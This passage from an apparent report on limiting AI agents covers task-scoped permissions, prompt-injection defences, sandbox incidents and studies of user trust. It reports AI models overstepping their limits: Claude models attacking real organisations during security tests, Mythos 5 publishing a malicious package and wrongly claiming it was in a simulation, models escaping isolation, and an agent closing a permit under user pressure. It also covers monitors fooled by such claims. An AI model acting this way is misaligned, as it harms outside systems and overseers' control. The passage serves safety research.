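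Restrictions can reduce an agent's performance much more when it works by looking at a screen and clicking, since it normally decides each click after seeing the last result. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Hanna Foerster and colleagues had a model write the whole plan, with branches for different situations, before the agent looked at anything that might be malicious. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. An attacker could still alter the screen so that the agent took the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

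These tests used particular attacks, and a determined attacker would adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tuned their attacks to 12 published defences, which relied on instructions, extra training or detection, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Rules that software enforces outside the model should hold up better, because rewording an attack does not give the agent a tool it lacks, though an attacker can still look for faults in the rules. GPT-4o is also an old model, and simple injections work less often on newer ones, so its attack rates are a poor guide to current agents. The 17% figure should stay accurate for longer, since it depends on which tools a job needs.

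### Fixed permissions and permissions set for each task

Companies usually give an agent a fixed set of permissions at setup, so it holds every permission its role might require, even during a task that needs only one. Noyan's paper *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues for granting permissions task by task instead. Its reason is that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not hold, however well it reasons.

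Noyan's design limits an agent's permissions with three kinds of rule. The agent's role sets the maximum permissions it can have. Within that maximum, a classifier uses the task's context to decide which permissions the task needs. Company policy then forbids certain combinations of permissions, whatever the task. A company can enforce these rules or only log requests that do not fit the task. The log might reveal an agent that is behaving oddly.

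As a rough illustration, suppose Nadia's assistant does 100 tasks a day, 20 of which involve sending email. With fixed permissions, a malicious message could make it send something during any of the 100. A perfect classifier would limit that risk to the 20 email tasks. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction would grant sending in four of the other 80 tasks and withhold it in one of the 20, leaving 23 tasks exposed and causing one to fail unnecessarily each day. Users may then ask for wider permissions to stop the failures, but AWS warns against granting such requests without finding out why the agent was refused.

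The classifier must also be hard to fool. If it reads the stranger's email as well as Nadia's request, the stranger can try to trick it into classifying the task as one that needs more access. AgentDojo's tool filter avoided this by choosing the tools before the agent read any outside data.

Noyan has not yet shown that the design works better than fixed permissions. The paper provides 600 invented workplace requests for testing, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. People reviewed 60 of the labels, and their agreement score was 0.967 out of 1. That score was calculated after they had settled their disagreements, so it is weak evidence of how hard the labels were to assign. Revising the requests and the company policy together reduced the number of cases that exceeded a role's permission limit from 46 to three. This made the material more consistent, but Noyan did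 not measure attacks stopped or tasks completed.

Outsiders can understand and check fixed permissions, which matters for public trust. An auditor can test the claim "This assistant can never move money" by inspecting the tool list. A customer learns much less from "It can move money when a classifier judges that the task calls for it," even if that system is safer on average. Noyan proposes a fixed upper limit on permissions, with narrower permissions set within it, which would keep the first claim true.

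### Harm that permissions allow

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. A scheduling assistant can offer someone the hour its user had kept free for her daughter's school play. An assistant that reads hotel reviews may recommend a terrible hotel because the owner planted false praise. Neither assistant breaks a permission rule, since proposing times and reading reviews are what they are for. Limiting the number or value of actions would help in some jobs, such as issuing refunds. Otherwise, preventing such errors depends on the model's judgement and on people who check its work.

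Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may seem low-risk to the team that approves it, but the agent can combine what it finds in all four and take a series of actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Such access often grows gradually, as when a team lets an agent read records, later wants it to fix the errors it finds, and adds broad permission to change them.

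People can forbid a bad combination of permissions only if they think of it first. Noyan's 15 permissions form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, which a patient reviewer could check. But they form 32,768 sets in all, and a real company has far more than 15 permissions. The order of actions matters too, because reading a secret file and then opening a web page is more dangerous than doing the reverse. Rules about data flow cover many of these cases at once, which is one reason to accept their drawbacks, but they still work only if someone has labelled the secret file as secret.

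### Test environments that were not isolated

Permissions also fail when someone sets them up wrongly. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In the exercises, a model had to find hidden information on a practice machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that come with released products.

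The declared scope was therefore a sealed exercise, but the enforced scope included much of the internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the task because its systems were reachable and its name matched the fictional target's. In effect, the model inferred from its access that it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

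Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. In replays with stronger evidence, it made further attacks and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model, which Anthropic uses internally, stopped on its own once it identified the systems as real, but it carried on in most replays.

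Nobody noticed the incidents when they happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three in July, after the company had reviewed its records. A search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth, which had happened in January and became known in August. The open connection made no difference to a model that stayed inside the exercise, so the tests would have looked normal. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in systems where a mistake allows access.

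In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, though it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Both views can be right, because poor isolation made the attacks possible and a better-behaved model would have stopped when it noticed where it was.

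Not every case that summer involved a wrong setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A company therefore has to ask whether a boundary is correctly configured, whether it is narrow enough, and whether the model can get through it.

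A small program inside the test environment could catch some configuration mistakes by trying to reach the outside world before each test, which would start only if the attempt failed. In Anthropic's later tests, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set of monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

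### A rule that depends on the model's conduct

If no set of permissions is both complete and certain to work, models that respect unenforced limits would help. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* ("Microsoft orders its AI models not to hack systems or deceive people"), reports that the code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task.

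Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company planned to gather public comments, publish a revision towards the end of the year and use the revision to guide its models from 2027.

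A rule of this kind covers situations that permission lists miss. In Anthropic's exercises, a model that followed it would have stopped and reported that it could not find the hidden information without leaving the exercise, even if no engineer had foreseen the open connection. But the rule is only part of the declared scope until training makes the model follow it, and even then nothing outside the model guarantees that it will.

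Agents often break rules that exist only in their instructions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 invented scenarios, in which a simulated user pressed the agent to act unsafely. On average, a language model acting as judge rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe. In one scenario, an agent handling building permits had to leave a permit open while a fire-safety inspection was outstanding. The agent looked up the record, which showed the inspection was outstanding, but closed the permit after two more messages from the impatient user.

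Firmer instructions helped somewhat. The researchers ran each scenario twice, once telling the agent it was trusted to work independently and once warning it that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited. The warning lowered the share of unsafe runs for most types of risk. The scenarios were designed to cause failures, and some of the models were old, so the results don't imply that half of everyday tasks would go this way. Still, the permit agent had a tool it was not supposed to use yet. A developer could have blocked that tool until the inspection record showed a pass, so that the agent could not use it early however impatient the user was.

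### Evidence for relying on conduct

Anthropic has run something close to a direct test of Microsoft's rule, though on its own models. It simulated the conditions of the incidents, including an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, so a model that kept to the rules had to fail. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but a company could not reasonably give an agent wide access and rely on it to stay within its task if it fails to do so in three runs out of ten.

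Low rates in such a test would be better evidence if the model could not tell it was a test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better with a real company's systems, or they might wrongly conclude that those systems were simulated too, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Comparing simulations with records of real use, where a model sometimes meets a task it cannot finish within the rules, would help to show which is more likely.

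By the rule of three, showing that a model works around its rules in fewer than one in 10,000 such situations takes about 30,000 independent tests without a single failure. The real incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work per run. Even at 10 hours each, 30,000 tests would take 34 years if run one after another. A developer can run many at once, but someone still has to pay for them and check the results. Shorter tests cost less, but they may miss the recklessness that develops after hours without progress.

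The tests should also vary how rules and tasks conflict. Anthropic's checks before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope, so they did not predict what happened. A developer can add each new situation after an incident, but good results on situations the model has already been trained for are weaker evidence of how it will handle the next one. Outside testers who write their own cases and keep them secret would provide stronger evidence. They should also record how often the model abandons tasks it could have finished within the rules, because a model that gives up at the first error message would pass a test of restraint but be useless at work.

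How much evidence of an agent's reliability is enough depends on what other safeguards limit the harm it can do. If Nadia's assistant can write only to Tom and she reads each message, a 1% chance that it ignores an instruction is a nuisance. An agent that can publish software to thousands of computers must ignore instructions far less often, and the company running it should still remove that permission whenever the task doesn't require it.

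## Experiments on what users believe about an AI system's scope

Users rarely see the filters and permissions that limit an AI system. They judge its scope from its name, what its interface displays, the permissions it asks for and how it handled their last request. Researchers have studied all of these cues, and what users believe about a system's scope often differs from what companies declare or enforce.

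### Specialist labels

Researchers can test whether looking narrow raises trust by changing only a system's label. Koh and Sundar (2010) did this in *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*. They started by asking whether shoppers trust wine recommendations from wine.com more than those from Costco, which sells almost everything. They had 124 people shop for wine on a website made for the experiment, and presented the website, the software agent that recommended wines and the computer as either specialist or generalist, which gave eight combinations. All three labels affected people's trust and how long they took to decide.

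A companion experiment with 140 people, *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media* (2010), shows the direction of the effect most clearly. Participants trusted a specialist agent more than a generalist one. When the agent was a specialist, they also trusted the website and the product descriptions more, although the agent's specialisation gave no information about either.

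Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tried a similar comparison on generative AI with a much larger sample. They showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which someone asked for health advice, such as whether to go to hospital with chest discomfort. Some participants learned that the advice came from a licensed nurse, some that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and the rest that it came from ChatGPT, which the researchers described as not purpose-built for clinical use. These were the average ratings:

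| Rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Goodwill of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

People trusted the human nurse most, and they trusted the specialist AI no more than the general one, ChatGPT. The study was large enough to rule out much of a benefit from specialization. Based on the standard errors, the 95% interval for the specialist AI's credibility runs from about 0.22 points below ChatGPT's to 0.06 points above it. The researchers excluded anyone who could not say where the advice came from, so the remaining participants had not overlooked the label.

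The content of the advice affected its credibility more than which AI gave it. Participants rated advice that matched common sense 0.34 points more credible than accurate advice that went against it, and the gap grew to 0.48 points when the question was about chest pain. Common sense is a poor way to check a medical system, whatever its scope, because an answer can sound sensible and be wrong.

The label may have worked on some people. Participants who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, while ratings of ChatGPT showed no such pattern. But the correlation was weak (0.18) and came from an exploratory analysis.

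### Showing one function or three

A company can also make an assistant look narrow by displaying fewer functions. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 people a Reddit page about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant added. For about half of them, the assistant only summarised the post. For the others, it also labelled the post's topics and checked its facts. A heading gave the number of functions.

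Participants saw the three-function assistant as broader, as intended, but the extra functions had no reliable effect on how able, honest or well-meaning they thought it was. All three estimates slightly favoured the broader assistant, so there was no hint that looking narrow helped. The broader assistant also gave people more to read, which alone could have made it seem more useful.

About 17% of the people who saw a single function later said the assistant had performed more than one, even though they had just looked at a panel with one output and a heading that gave the number. If that many people can miss such a simple limit, a company should not expect customers to remember a sentence about scope on its help page.

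### Why the results differ

Landrum and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that each participant saw only one source and so had nothing to compare it with. That may have weakened the label's effect, but it does not explain the contrast with the 2010 wine experiment, in which each participant also saw only one combination.

Familiarity is a more promising explanation. Nobody in the health experiment had used the AI nurse before, while many had used or heard of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reputation may therefore have cancelled out any benefit of the nurse's specialisation. An experiment could separate the effects of familiarity and specialisation by comparing two invented systems, or by offering ChatGPT under its own name with and without a medical label.

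People's expectations of general systems have probably changed too. In 2010, people had no obvious reason to think that a shop that sold everything knew about wine. Now, someone who has seen a chatbot explain both a tax form and a rash may assume that it knows as much about medicine as any specialist AI. This assumption has some basis for written medical questions, on which general models have outperformed clinical products.

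The experiments also measured different things. Choosing a bottle of wine is a matter of taste and carries little risk, so people may rely on a label more than they would when asking about chest pain. Both versions of Mao and colleagues' assistant dealt with the same post, so their experiment did not vary specialisation in a subject. The wine experiment spread 124 people over eight combinations, about 15 in each, so its results on how the labels interacted are less certain than a comparison of two large groups would be.

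The wording around a purpose may also matter. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) asked more than 450 people to choose between invented systems with named purposes, such as listening for signs of dementia or examining photographs of skin. Inie described each system in several ways, some more technical and some closer to excited news coverage, and the wording influenced some people's judgements. The results of an experiment on labels may therefore depend partly on how well the researchers wrote them.

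None of these experiments varied how good the system was, so none tested for warranted trust in the way Jacovi and Miller proposed. There is only weak evidence that appearing narrow makes people trust current AI systems more.

### What Android users understood

A system's limits can inform people's trust only if people understand them. Researchers had an early chance to test this with phones. Around 2011, Google's Android system showed users a list of the permissions an app would have, such as reading the calendar or sending text messages, before they installed it. The list was much shorter than most privacy notices, and the phone enforced it.

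Most Android users didn't look at an app's list of permissions when they installed it. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online for *Android Permissions* (2012), and about 17% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the list existed.

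In the online survey, each person took a quiz on three permissions, choosing from a list what each one allowed. Eight of 302 people, or about 3%, got all three completely right. Overall, 21% of the answers were completely correct, but 53% included at least one correct choice. People often had a rough idea of what a permission covered but were wrong about its limits.

Of those asked about permission to read text messages, 39% thought it also covered email. Android listed another permission, which let an app make phone calls, under the accurate but misleading heading "Services that cost you money". Some 35% correctly said that this permission allowed calls, but 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

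A careful minority did use the lists. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Six of the 25 had learned about permissions from reviews in which other people argued about what an app needed. Felt and colleagues thought that such reviews could protect users who never read the list, much as campaign groups that study privacy policies protect people who don't read them.

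### How often people approve an agent's requests

Android later began asking for many permissions when an app first needed them. Today's agents often ask as they work too, but they can ask hundreds of times in a session. Some requests are also harder to understand than "read your calendar". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script, where approval allows everything the script contains. The paper counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports, mostly because users had switched to approving everything automatically.

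Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The company's earlier figure was 93%. These rates alone don't show that users are inattentive. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%. To measure attention, a researcher has to know which requests users should have refused.

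Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The company published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where a destroyed file would not have been their own, and people may well be more careful with their own work. The practice environment is less likely to explain the decline over a session, since it was there from the start, but the people who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who didn't.

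Users of the same agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans describe whole tasks and appear less often than requests to run single commands, so users may spend more time on them. But users may also reject a plan because they want the work done another way, a reason unrelated to safety.

Many users avoid the requests by writing standing permissions. Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of its command-line version had created one by June 2026. A common type lets the agent run any Python code, which in practice is almost as broad as letting it run any command.

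### What developers say about permissions

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

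These self-reported figures probably overstate how diligent the respondents were. In the survey, 73% also said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent.

The survey is better evidence of which limits reassure people. In it, 81% said they were more likely to grant a permission with a clearly bounded scope, and 82% said the same about an agent working in an isolated environment. 98% were more willing to let an agent read than make changes. Limits seem to make these users more trusting, at least by their own account. But their comfort with letting an agent read is partly misplaced if the agent can also open web pages, as Nadia's assistant could.

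Two thirds of participants were also less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. When people can see what the agent is asking for, they check its conduct against its purpose, which is how a clear purpose is supposed to help. This is hard to keep up over hundreds of requests, some of which nobody could interpret at a glance.

### Rules that people write for themselves

People might do better if they set the limits in advance, in ordinary language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the participant's task required.

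One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group that wrote its own rules was the least protected. It stopped about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 54% in the group with the model and 60% in the group that decided everything. Most rules had settled nothing, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the assistant then asked, they usually agreed:

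| Action beyond the task | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Delete an old work timesheet for good | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
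| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

The last column leaves out people who chose "never", who were presumably the most cautious. If every participant in the rules group is counted, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, so the gap shrinks but does not disappear. Yan randomly assigned only the first participants and later recruited more people for the rules group alone, so the groups may have differed from the start.

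Not every approval was a mistake. Calling the airport is helpful, and some people might want the insurance. Excluding the airport call, people who were asked about every action approved 32% of the excessive ones. Those approvals still included many for reading private messages and permanently deleting a file, which the task gave the assistant no reason to do.

It is unclear why writing rules would make people more lenient. They may have felt that they had already made the important decision, or assumed that anything the assistant still asked about had passed some check. They did not notice the weaker protection. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, and the ratings did not differ reliably between groups.

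The people who decided on every action refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. They saw only 18 requests, each in plain words with the amount or recipient included, while the testers saw commands, sometimes dozens of them. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered, but they suggest that an approval rate depends as much on how a request is written and how often it appears as on the person reading it.

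### Guessing what a general model can do

A general chatbot often has no declared job and no list of permissions to read, so people try it on a few things and guess what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) explain why these guesses matter and measure them.

Let *t*(*x*) be 1 if a model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. A system with one fixed job receives each question with frequency *p*(*x*), and its accuracy in use is the sum of *p*(*x*)*t*(*x*) over all questions. People using a general model choose questions they expect it to answer correctly. The frequency becomes *h*(*x*), which depends on what people believe about the model, and its accuracy in use is the sum of *h*(*x*)*t*(*x*). A model can therefore have low accuracy in use because it answers too few questions correctly, or because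 people misjudge which questions it will get right.

One of the paper's examples, with numbers added, shows how a more capable model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A student tries both. She sees that the first is good only for arithmetic, so she gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The second impresses her so much that she gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and it gets all the basic calculus questions wrong and the other 200 right. If a wrong answer does her more harm than a right one does good, she would have been better off with the weaker model.

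An enforced bound would have protected her from this mistake. If the second model had refused all calculus, she would have lost 100 right answers and avoided 100 wrong ones. Whether that would have been better for her depends on what she uses the answers for.

To study how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of test. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to produce a change.

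People's revisions were consistent enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn to predict them. It could tell a pair that changed someone's mind from one that didn't about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

People's expectations did not always match what the models could do. After seeing a model answer one economics problem correctly, people became more confident that it could do simple arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 got the arithmetic wrong. The inference would be reasonable about a person, since people who can solve economics problems can almost always add.

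Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well their successes and failures matched people's expectations. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user willing to rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong. For a user who needs to be 99% sure because mistakes would be serious, it had the worst score, 0.379, below the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much weaker model. GPT-4's correct answers had made people too confident about the questions it would get wrong.

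The gap between those last two scores is small, and both are based on BERT's estimates of what people would believe, not on people using the models. The models are also several generations old. Current ones would get far fewer of these questions wrong, making overconfidence less harmful. But if the remaining mistakes are scattered among harder questions, users may find them no easier to predict.

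According to the summary in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), *Belief updating and delegation in multi-task human-AI interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people's expectations of a multi-purpose AI system depend on the order in which they encounter its abilities, and that people adjust those expectations cautiously from one task to the next. Someone who first asks for a wedding speech might then expect too much or too little when they ask about a contract. A system with one job reduces this problem because its first task resembles the later ones.

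### Trust that changes with the task

Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general agent that can read files, run commands and send messages as well as answer questions. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
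| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students' trust in the agent varied by task. They were fairly content to let it work on four of the tasks, but they trusted it less with the email, and almost all of them wanted it to ask first. The assignment check caused no such reaction, although the researchers had rated it as the task with the highest stakes. In that task, the agent only told the student which file to submit, and the student could look before doing anything. The email reached someone else and could not be taken back.

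All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, though many thought the email itself was fine. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", when a person accepts that the agent did the work well but regrets that it acted without their permission. The same regret appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file.

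In one sense the students had given permission, because the task told them to have the agent write and send the email. One student acknowledged asking for this but still thought the agent should have stopped to let a person review the email. The enforced and declared scopes both included sending, but the student believed they had authorised something narrower, and the interface did not show the difference until the email had been sent.

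Some students may also have trusted the agent less simply because it wrote a worse email, as the email task had the lowest success rating (3.70). Comments from students who liked the result suggest that this does not fully explain the drop in trust, but the ratings cannot separate the two explanations.

With 20 participants, the averages are also imprecise. The 95% interval for trust in the email task runs from about 2.7 to 3.5. Even when all 20 students made the same complaint, as many as 14% of similar students might not make it. The researchers had also asked each participant to name the most confusing or risky part of the task, which invites complaints.

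The study had other limitations. All the students studied computing at one American university and did the tasks in the same order, so the email always came second, when the agent was still new to them. They used invented documents and a test email account. The version of OpenClaw in the study sent emails without showing a draft, so the result partly reflects that design. An agent that showed the email first might have caused no regret.

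Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a narrow subject is the limit people most want on an agent. The students let a general agent search their files and advise them on internships, but objected when it did something irreversible. An agent confined to email would have had a much narrower purpose than OpenClaw, but it would have upset them just as much by sending that message without showing it to them first.

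At the end, they rated their preference for the agent to ask before important actions 4.60 out of 5. Yan's participants had that protection and still approved many actions their tasks did not call for. An agent that asked only before steps it could not undo would interrupt people less often, and they might then read the requests more carefully. To test this, researchers would have to plant a bad action among the few remaining requests and count how many people refused it.

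## Surveys on specific uses and open-ended AI

Americans often view particular uses of AI more favourably than AI in general. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that in early October, 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, yet 67% found its potential use in detecting cyberattacks appealing. Perhaps people distrust "AI" because it could do anything, while a named use has limits they can understand. But a pollster who names a use also gives respondents an idea of its benefits, the consequences of a mistake and sometimes who runs the system, any of which could change their answers.

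A survey question can name a specific use without specifying a narrow AI system. A hospital could translate for patients with a general-purpose model or with software that only translates, and someone who approves of "AI translating for patients" has not said which they have in mind.

### Trust before and after 65 good examples

In September 2026 the polling company Morning Consult showed 1,522 American adults 65 real examples of AI in use. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 41% trusted AI before seeing the examples and 55% did afterwards. The margin of error was three points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

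One of the most persuasive examples was a tool that flagged more than 130,000 at-risk veterans and helped connect them to care. Some 56% of respondents said it made them trust AI "somewhat" or "a lot" more. Another was a system at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital, that cut deaths from sepsis by about 20%, and 54% said it made them trust AI more.

This doesn't show that people trust narrow systems more, because all 65 examples were positive. The sepsis system has a narrow purpose, but respondents also learned that it saved lives and that a famous hospital used it. A sepsis system that missed most cases would have just as narrow a purpose, but reading about it would probably have lowered their trust.

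People who have just read dozens of success stories can also guess which answer the pollster expects. Scribner doesn't mention a comparison group that answered the trust question twice without reading the examples, or one that read about a general chatbot doing something equally useful.

The effect may not last either, because outside a survey people also hear about AI's failures. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans were becoming more negative about AI even as they recognised its practical benefits.

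### Narrow uses that Americans reject

Surveys that ask about many uses separately are more informative, because some of those uses are unpopular. The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

| Area | Big or small role | No role at all |
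|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 12% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% | 13% |
| Searching for fraud in benefit claims | 70% | 15% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 22% |
| Providing mental health support | 46% | 36% |
| Selecting who serves on a jury | 33% | 47% |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 27% | 60% |
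| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11% | 73% |

Support ranges from 74% to 11%, and narrowness does not explain the order. Judging whether two people could fall in love is a single, easily understood job, yet fewer people would let AI do it than would let AI play some part in governing a country, which is about the least bounded job on the list. Respondents who accepted a small role in government may have been thinking of something modest, such as analysing statistics. Even so, the love and faith results show that people can understand a narrow purpose and still not want AI to serve it.

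*From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) found more negative than positive reactions to all seven uses in another set of questions, though many people had no opinion either way.

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), Pew's newest comparison, covers eight healthcare tasks. For each task, 3,488 adults could accept AI working alone, accept it with a final human review, or reject it. Translating for patients was the most acceptable task, with 26% willing to let AI do it alone, 52% wanting a human review and 12% wanting no AI. Deciding insurance claims was the least acceptable, with only 5% willing to let AI do it alone and 46% wanting no AI.

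An insurance claim is at least as well defined as a translation, so the difference in trust probably depends more on what people could lose and who gains from a refusal. Paaßen and colleagues describe a health insurer whose scoring system has a clear purpose that works against its customers, which shows why such distrust can be reasonable.

The survey also asked about prescription refills, a task much like the pharmacy assistant's. Among adults with higher incomes, 86% were open to AI handling refills, alone or with review, compared with 59% of those with lower incomes. Both groups answered the same question, so its wording cannot explain the gap.

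### A general chatbot compared with a narrow one

In Britain, a general system was more popular than a narrow one that may use the same technology. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. The researchers asked how beneficial people thought each of eight uses would be and, separately, how much it concerned them. These are the results for six of the eight:

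| Use | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose language models | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |

The researchers also subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating. General-purpose language models averaged +0.38, while mental health chatbots averaged −0.56. If open-endedness were the main reason for distrust, the general-purpose models should have scored lower.

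The two differ in more than scope. A person in distress is more vulnerable than someone who wants help with an email, and the researchers suggest that this sensitivity may explain the result. They call this speculative, partly because respondents may not have known that a mental health chatbot can run on a general model.

People's willingness to use the general models also varied by task. While 67% had used them, or were open to using them, to search for answers and recommendations, only 53% said the same for job applications. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that some people may be reluctant to use a general tool for a specialised task such as legal guidance. This would fit the idea that people prefer bounded systems, but they may equally want a human to do the work, and the survey did not ask for their reasons.

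### What "AI" means in a general poll

General questions about AI often measure something other than trust in a system. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of American adults surveyed in February 2026 expected AI to affect society positively over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative effect. Someone could expect a negative effect because they fear for their job, while trusting every AI system they use.

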